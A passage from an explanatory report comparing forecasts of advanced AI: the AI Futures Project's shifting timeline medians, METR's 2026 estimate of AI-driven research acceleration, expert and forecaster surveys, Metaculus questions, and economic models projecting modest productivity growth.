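In August, Kokotajlo's actual median was November 2027, six months earlier than this calculation gives. Unlike the full model, the formula doesn't account for the doubling time shrinking as automation nears completion, or for AI speeding up the research that improves AI.

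All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which surprised him and made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between three separate teams would be, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors also admit that they might have unknowingly favored numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

### How the medians have moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
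|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | Published with *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons doubling faster; stronger coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New evidence from uplift and revenue |
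| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | Same range | Same |

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, and it says that improvements to its model changed its views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's median estimates, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. That estimate fell partly because the project fixed a bug, and partly because it dropped the old model's hidden assumption that if AI doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder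 to find. Assuming slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, counting chips for experiments as a limit on research added another, and changes to other estimates, mostly about time horizons, added the fifth.

Evidence drove the move back to earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the time-horizon doubling time after METR revised its measurements and tested newer models. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgment about what the evidence means, and Lifland didn't make it. The update also cited the pace of events, which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had put at about 65% of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

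The August changes were smaller. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with the group for the first time, gave a median of January 2029. He thought the simulation was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

Not all rows in the table can be compared directly, because the milestone changes. Kokotajlo's 2028 date was for a superhuman coder, a harder target than the one he later dated to late 2029, so his forecast moved back by more than the difference between the two dates. Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to the start of 2035 in January 2026, a delay of about four years. Comparing his 2035 date with the 2027 that one version of the old model gave for a superhuman coder would make the delay appear to be eight years, because the two dates are for different milestones.

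The dates are conditional on development at the fastest technically feasible pace, which the authors made explicit only in August 2026. Shortages of chips or power can still delay a milestone in the model. Before August, the published notes had implied that the authors were allowing for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors were assuming there would be none. The older medians therefore rest on slightly different assumptions, and it isn't possible to say how different.

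### What the model missed in November 2026

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speedup of 1.7 due to AI alone (80% of one doubling, or 2^0.8). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

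A speedup of 1.7 in this sense is a stronger claim than an uplift of 1.7 for engineers, because it applies to the company's overall progress, which also needs computing power. METR (2026) guessed in July that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research and development as a whole.

A result to which the model gave less than a 4% chance could be a fluke or a measurement error. If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution to it is only about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. The authors mostly concluded that their model was wrong, but they reached no firm conclusion about whether the errors were in their estimates or in the equations.

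One of the main causes they suspect is coding by AI that is almost an Automated Coder. The model is sensitive in that range, where going from 80% to 90% automation can double the speed of the work. They also infer that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently added more to research speed than earlier points did.

Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of AI takeoff, reached a similar diagnosis from outside the group. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links: from more capable AI to more research labor, from labor to total research effort, and from effort to better AI. The first link proved much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only a little about the second, where a shortage of chips for experiments could still limit research later, and about the third. So he now expects full automation of AI research considerably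 sooner, but he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Lifland and colleagues then reused the old model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months after the post.

The filter selects unusual runs. To reach a speedup of 1.7 so early, a simulated AI usually needs good research taste already, and in the median surviving run it matched a median human researcher by September 2026. An AI that good is already close to matching the best researchers, and in the simulation its own work speeds up its remaining progress. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the rise in most of the surviving runs.

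It would be odd to trust the February date very far. It comes from the far edge of a model whose authors had just concluded that it was wrong, and if the fault lies in the equations, filtering the runs doesn't remove it. They checked it against simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
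| Research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labor uplift that employees report, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Most of these leave out further speedup from automation, which makes them conservative. But they all draw on METR's report or on information from Anthropic, so an error in either would bias several of them in the same direction. The authors settled on "at some point in 2027" for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

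The forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is less well supported. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern AI research at one company, while the model treats the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything as one more stage of the same process. People with long timelines mostly dispute that step. They expect AI to need data from medicine, law or management that AI research can't supply, so faster research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that extra chips for experiments explain part of the acceleration, which would lower the 1.7 figure. The AI Futures Project had itself described the model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

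## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a handful of people who work closely together and already expected fast progress. Surveying thousands of researchers reduces the influence of any one group. It also includes people in robotics, vision or statistics, who may see obstacles that someone focused on coding agents would miss. Repeating the same question for years lets readers track changes in opinion without having to account for changes to a forecasting model.

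Averaging many answers cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that most people share. Grace and colleagues point out that their 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than their 2022 forecast only because more people replied. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but the researchers disagree as much as before.

### How the 2023 survey found its respondents

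AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) set out to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of these researchers, or 92%, and ran a pilot on a random sample of 2,006, offering payment to half. After comparing the two halves, they offered everyone $50. About 1,600 addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

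The 85% who didn't reply could think differently. If the people who replied gave some milestone a 50% chance on average, and the rest would have given it 40%, the average for the whole group would be 41.5%.

In *FAQ*, a response to critics of the surveys, Grace (2025) argues that nonresponse probably did not distort the results much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about AI risk had little reason to opt in or out. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average invitee. These researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so a complete sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

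In Grace's survey, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe as respondents overall, 5%. This result, Grace's best evidence, makes it unlikely that worried people drove the risk figures, but it supports the forecast dates only indirectly.

### From 1,714 answers to one year

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats for the questions about timing. In the fixed-probability format, people estimated how many years it would be until high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-year format, they estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person thus supplied three points on a curve of probability against time.

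*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) returns to the raw data and shows that the question format changed the answers a great deal. In the fixed-probability group, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. In the fixed-year group, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Because the formats were assigned at random, the wording must explain nearly all of this difference.

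To combine the two formats, the team fitted a curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. For each respondent, the team chose the k and θ that made this sum as small as possible:

error = Σ [pᵢ − F(tᵢ; k, θ)]²

Here pᵢ is the probability at one of the three points, tᵢ is the number of years, and F is the curve's probability of arrival within that time. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three points exactly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski also tried curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed.

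The last step, combining the curves, matters more. For each future year t, the team took the plain average of everyone's probabilities:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published date is the year in which P reaches 50%. N was 1,714 for high-level machine intelligence and 774 for full automation of labor. Averaging the years themselves would have let a few extreme answers distort the result. When people were asked how many years it would take for full automation of labor to have a 50% chance, a few gave such large numbers that the mean was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70.

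Averaging probabilities gives a confident minority a lot of influence. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2047 at 5%, 15% and 90%, their median is 15% but their average is 37%, although two of them think it unlikely. Adamczewski used medians, pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The 2073 date isn't a correction of the published ones, because Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and pooling combines answers to two different questions. The spread of answers is more informative. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

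### The gap between tasks and jobs

By the original method, the 2023 survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2027, two years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the chance of full automation of labor at 10% by 2037. The dates for a 50% chance moved earlier by much more.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
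|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

According to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, Grace meant "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation, so if anything, respondents should have given a later date for tasks than for occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if respondents thought disruption was quite likely, and probably few did. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the curve for tasks reaches 80% in 2110, when the curve for occupations reaches 50%. Even if a disruption ruled out automation completely, respondents would have to give it a chance of about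 37% to bring 80% down to 50%.

The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. Before being asked about full automation, people in the occupations group forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

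The size of the gap suggests that most respondents don't have a settled date in mind and work one out on the spot, based on whatever the question makes them think of. The dates are therefore less reliable than changes between surveys with the same wording. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year. It then moved by 13 years in 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but respondents from the new ones held similar views to the rest, so the larger pool doesn't explain the shift.

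A third question gives some support to the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is close to the 24-year forecast for every task and far from the 93-year forecast for every occupation. But this figure is for the median area, and AI won't be able to do everything until the slowest area reaches human-level performance.

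The researchers disagree with *AI 2027* even more about the speed of takeoff than about arrival dates. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how soon after high-level machine intelligence exists machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. *AI 2027* goes from automated coding, a much lower level of ability than high-level machine intelligence, to superintelligence in nine months. Still, about half of the researchers gave at least roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

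All these answers date from October 2023, before most of the progress that the AI Futures Project's model draws on. Grace ran another survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog had not posted them by May 2026. Since the forecast moved by 13 years between the last two published surveys, the 2047 date is a poor guide to what AI researchers think at the end of 2026.

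### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids much of this delay. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* to track expert views on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each month, panelists answer a new set of questions, called a wave, and explain their forecasts in writing. Some of these written answers become new questions. For example, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the organizers asked people to list AI's cognitive limitations and based a later forecasting question on the most common replies.

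In Wave 8, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

A common objection to surveys of AI researchers is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack forecasting skill, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. But the superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, which is some evidence that a lack of forecasting skill didn't make the experts' dates too early.

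Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve in much less than 20 years, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to events that far away. Their views have also changed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the 50% date for advanced AI, under a different definition, at 2060. Grace makes a more modest case for surveying researchers, arguing that governments deciding whether to speed up or regulate AI already act on guesses about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

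Wave 8 also repeated a question from the panel's first wave, held about nine months earlier. Panelists gave the chance that AI would reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The writer Nate Silver uses this scale to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

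| Same people, asked twice | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average expected level | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters' average expected level | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public's average expected level | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely | 38% | 53% |

Expectations rose overall, but not among all participants. About 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

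### Do strict definitions explain the late dates?

People who expect AGI soon often reply that the panel's definition is too demanding. A system could transform most office work and still not qualify because it couldn't match excellent performers in a few unusual professions. A company's best system also wouldn't count if the company kept it for its own use.

The panel's other answers give this reply some support. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, putting it at least on a par with agriculture. Yet the median expert gave an unconditional chance of only about 20% that AGI would arrive by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many panelists seem to expect enormous effects from AI that would not meet the definition of AGI.

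The rule that most panelists must agree AGI exists could add further delay. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, and thinks colleagues will take three years to admit it, should answer 2043. An earlier question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid", but the published summary described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed that these are different quantities. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they are certain that progress will not be rapid. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority agrees.

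Strict wording can explain a gap of some years, but hardly the two decades between 2027 and 2050. Most of the panel must also doubt that automated AI research will come that soon or lead to general ability that quickly.

The panel's date also allows for government intervention, which the question doesn't rule out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could keep a system off the market without necessarily slowing research.

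Wave 9, in May and June 2026, did not repeat the question about when AGI would arrive, and the institute planned to devote the next wave to AI's benefits. The 2050 date therefore predates METR's November report, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward. Some Wave 8 answers were out of date before the three-week survey closed. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the wave opened. Three days before it closed, METR published a measurement of just over three hours.

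### Groups that expect AGI sooner

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees about AGI. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The table compares these answers with those from the other groups and from Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join.

| Group | When asked | What must exist | Earlier point on the forecast | 50% chance |
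|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 20% by 2031 | 2047 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | A product that beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 25% by 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | – | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply | 25% by 2030 | 2033 |
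| Metaculus | October 2026 | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | 25% by March 2028 | November 2030 |

The safety leaders' date is 17 years earlier than that of the panel's experts, mostly because the two groups disagree about AI and not because the safety leaders used an easier definition. Their definition includes physical jobs, which the panel leaves out, and requires machines to be cheaper than workers, whereas the panel allows a system to cost five times as much. It is looser in other ways, since it exempts the hardest tenth of jobs and doesn't require a product on sale. But well over a tenth of jobs involve physical work, so it still requires capable robots. One respondent said that asking only about computer jobs would have brought the answer forward by one to three years.

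Selection explains a good part of that disagreement. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to make a career of preventing AI catastrophes, and the summit's organizers invited people who had made that their career. Half of the 59 respondents put their 50% date between 2031 and 2036, and none put it later than 2045. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, the middle 70% of answers in the fixed-probability format ran from 7 to 50 years. The safety leaders may agree closely only because they read each other's work and talk to one another.

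People who specialize in AI timelines have arguably at least thought about the question. Only about 10% of the researchers in the 2023 survey said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Before taking the survey, many of the others may never have considered when such machines would arrive. A broad sample therefore provides more independent but less considered opinions, and there is no obvious way to weigh independence against depth.

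Some people outside the safety field also expect AGI soon. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. That phrase is loose, so their answer is hard to compare with the other results.

### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

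In early December 2026, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 15, 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The rules require a single unified system to pass every test, so a company can't combine a chatbot with a separate robot controller. In one test, the system must reliably pass as human during a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio, in which judges deliberately ask hard questions. Longterm Wiki lists the other tests as robotic abilities and high scores on two benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and APPS for programming.

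These rules are oddly strict in that a brilliant artificial scientist would fail if it could not control a robot. Longterm Wiki notes that a system could also meet every requirement and still be unable to carry out a long project without supervision. The rules might therefore be met with little effect on work.

Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Among other things, a single system must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast was February 2027 in June 2025 and had slipped to September 2027 by late October 2026. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an earlier median of January 2026, down from 2050 in early 2020. A delay on this question could partly reflect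 a lack of interest in running the tests, because a company whose model could pass has little commercial reason to prove it on a 1980s video game.

The Metaculus median for the harder question has shifted by years in both directions. In February 2025, it was April 2030. By late October 2025, it had moved to June 2033, and over the following year it returned to almost the original date. The expected wait has therefore shrunk from about five years to a little over three.

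Kokotajlo's forecasts, like those on Metaculus, moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Metaculus users read the work of Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. The Metaculus question page lists the group's November 2026 update among the key factors for forecasters to consider.

Metaculus users are also closer to the AI Futures Project than to the surveyed researchers on takeoff speed. In October 2026, 357 of them gave a median of 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence, with the middle half of the forecast running from about 8 months to almost 10 years. The median researcher in 2023 gave only a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence within two years, even starting from machines that could already do every human task.

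## Economic models that project modest growth

Surveys of AI researchers and simulations like the AI Futures Model estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Most economic models of AI and growth instead assume a level, usually that of tools already on sale, and calculate how much more a country would produce by using them. These models don't estimate when superhuman AI will arrive, so a forecast of modest growth conflicts with a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 only if the economist also expects AI to stay near the assumed level.

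### Turning tasks into growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worked out the best-known of these estimates in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks and asks how many of them AI will make cheaper, and by how much. The calculation needs four numbers:

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings of how much of each task a large language model could do |
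| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision that compared the cost of a system with the wages it would save |
| Saving on labor costs in each task | 27% | The average of two studies, one of customer service staff (14%) and one of professional writing (40%) |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | National data, adjusted for exposure to AI |

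Multiplying the first two numbers shows that AI affects 4.6% of GDP. Multiplying the other two gives an average saving of 15% on the full cost of a task, since AI saves wages but not rent or machinery. The whole calculation is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

Total factor productivity ends up 0.7% higher after ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Hulten's theorem justifies the multiplication. Under the theorem, a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20%, the country can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. The calculation leaves out bookkeepers moving to other work and firms buying more bookkeeping. In a well-functioning market, people and machines are already where they earn the most, so moving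 a few of them adds almost nothing.

### From 0.07 points to 0.68

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get a result almost ten times as large. They keep labor's share at 57% and change the other three inputs:

| Change | Calculation | Productivity gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's numbers | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.07 points |
| Exposed share raised to 60% | 0.60 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.21 points |
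| Share worth automating raised to 50% | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.46 points |
| Cost saving raised to 40% | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 0.68 points |
| Highest plausible value of all three | 0.68 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 1.24 points |

The exposed share matters most and is also the least certain number. The 60% figure comes from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. The figure is a share of tasks, not of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume the two are similar. Another study they cite, which rated tasks directly, found an exposed share of only 18.5% in rich countries.

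The second change is easier to defend. Acemoglu's 23% is based on the assumption that AI will be no cheaper to run in ten years than it is today. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, the computer vision study itself projects that automation will pay off in about half of exposed tasks. For the third change, Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow.

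Aghion and Bunel give two ranges. The formula produces 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points, with 0.68 as the central case, and a separate comparison with electricity and computers gives 0.8 to 1.3. Karger and colleagues summarize these as a single range of 0.5 to 1.3.

### The Penn Wharton and OECD estimates

Economists who use the same data can disagree about exposure. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, puts the exposed share at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure. Both estimates start from ratings that sort tasks into five bands, and they differ only because the two economists interpret and weight those ratings differently. One band holds tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%, and the raters gave it a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean 50% and left the band out, while Arnon used the band's definition and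 counted these tasks at 70%. Arnon also gave more weight to the next band up.

Arnon then adds an adoption curve. With personal computers, the internet and cloud computing, between 40% and 50% of workers were using the technology ten years after its first mass-market product. If AI follows a similar path, Arnon projects that it will add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and 0.18 in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032 and fades as firms run out of profitable new uses. By 2035, GDP is 1.5% higher than it would be without AI, equal to about ten months of US growth at its usual pace. By 2075, it is 3.7% higher.

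In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, model many industries at once. If AI makes legal work cheaper, it also lowers costs for every firm that hires lawyers. Industries that AI barely affects limit overall growth. The paper estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity. Labor productivity, or output per worker, rises by more because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment.

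Acemoglu's 0.07 is not directly comparable with the top OECD figure of 1.3, which is for labor productivity. Haskel and Corrado put Acemoglu's estimate at 0.12 points for labor productivity, and the highest estimate in the literature at 3.5.

| Estimate | AI ability it assumes | Measure | Gain per year over about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Language models of GPT-4's generation, at constant cost | Total factor productivity | 0.07 points |
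| Arnon | The same task ratings, with savings that grow slowly from 25% to 40% | Total factor productivity | About 0.15 points, with a peak of 0.2 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | Gains that studies of existing tools have measured | Total factor productivity | 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | Existing tools with a wider reach, and computing costs that fall 22% a year | Total factor productivity | 0.68 points |
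| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* | Measured gains, in three scenarios | Labor productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points in the most exposed countries |

Haskel has also made an estimate without a list of exposed tasks, based on how much companies invest in software, research and other intangible assets and how much such investment has added to growth in the past. The central estimate, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, is that AI adds up to 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. This is some evidence that the modest results are not due to the task ratings alone.

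### How much AI official forecasts include

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to add very little to economic growth. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that this projection includes an extra 0.1 percentage points a year of total factor productivity growth from AI in the nonfarm business sector. That sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is roughly 0.075 percentage points a year, almost the same as Acemoglu's figure.

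CBO assumes AI with the abilities of "the generative AI applications currently in production" and expects their effects to be gradual, according to a passage quoted in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*. Lower immigration and an aging population slow the growth of the labor force, which offsets the gain from AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth, including inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year through 2036. With inflation at 2%, the top of that range is about 3% real growth.

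Private forecasters are slightly more optimistic. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reports expected growth of 2.1% to 2.4% in each year from 2026 to 2029. Its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) had reported 1.8% for both 2026 and 2028. These figures cover growth from all sources, so they don't show how much each forecaster attributes to AI. The November 2026 survey again showed continued growth and a low chance of a contraction, according to Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026).

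The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey of December 2026 forecast a similar path. Chinn reports in *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) that their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and that they thought a collapse in AI spending was its most likely cause. AI matters to this forecast because companies' heavy spending on data centers counts toward GDP immediately, whether or not the data centers ever raise productivity.

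### The case for modest growth

The economists' best argument is the historical record. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, a period that includes electrification, the car and the computer. Each new technology may have kept growth going as the gains from older ones ran out. AI could do the same, in which case it might add half a percentage point to productivity growth while total growth stays close to 2%.

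Electricity also took a long time to affect productivity. Factories at first replaced the steam engine or water wheel with an electric motor but kept the central shaft that drove every machine, so managers still had to group similar machines along it. They didn't rearrange their factories around the flow of work until the 1910s, when each machine could have its own small motor. Aghion and Bunel put the delay at about thirty years.

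Electrification in Europe coincided with a rise in labor productivity growth from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–1932, before growth fell to 1.4%. In the United States, computers and the internet coincided with a rise from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007, before growth fell to 1.0%. If AI matched electricity and added 1.3 points to CBO's projected 1.8% annual growth, the economy would double in about 23 years instead of 39. A decade of growth at that rate would be extraordinary, but the rate is still far below explosive growth.

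The delay is harder to apply to AI than the size of the boost. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay would put the gains in the mid-2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in the 2050s. The evidence so far doesn't settle which starting date is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effect on total productivity is still small and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

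Past technologies also differed in how long they raised growth. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research itself. The modest estimates mostly treat AI like the light bulb. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate could be a lower bound because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas, though it also ignores the risk that a few dominant companies will hold growth back.

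### Old models and large changes

An obvious objection is that the inputs describe outdated AI. Acemoglu and Arnon use exposure ratings based on what GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it. Some of the studies behind the cost savings are even older. The writing study tested the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, and the programming studies tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. By May 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was about three hours.

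Acemoglu argues, however, that early studies may exaggerate the gains from AI. They mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no agreed right answer, so AI may save less on it. This was a reasonable worry about the chatbots of 2023. How far it still applies depends on how quickly AI is improving at such work, which his model can't predict.

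Better AI would also make Hulten's theorem less reliable, because the theorem is accurate only for small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, people do more of it and redesign their work around it, so its share of the economy changes. The table applies the theorem to Acemoglu's numbers and to a hypothetical case in which AI cuts the cost of half the economy's tasks by 90%.

| Case | Hulten's rule | If firms must use tasks in fixed proportions | If each task keeps its share of spending |
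|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of GDP, 15% saving | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 50% of GDP, 90% saving | 45% | 82% | 216% |

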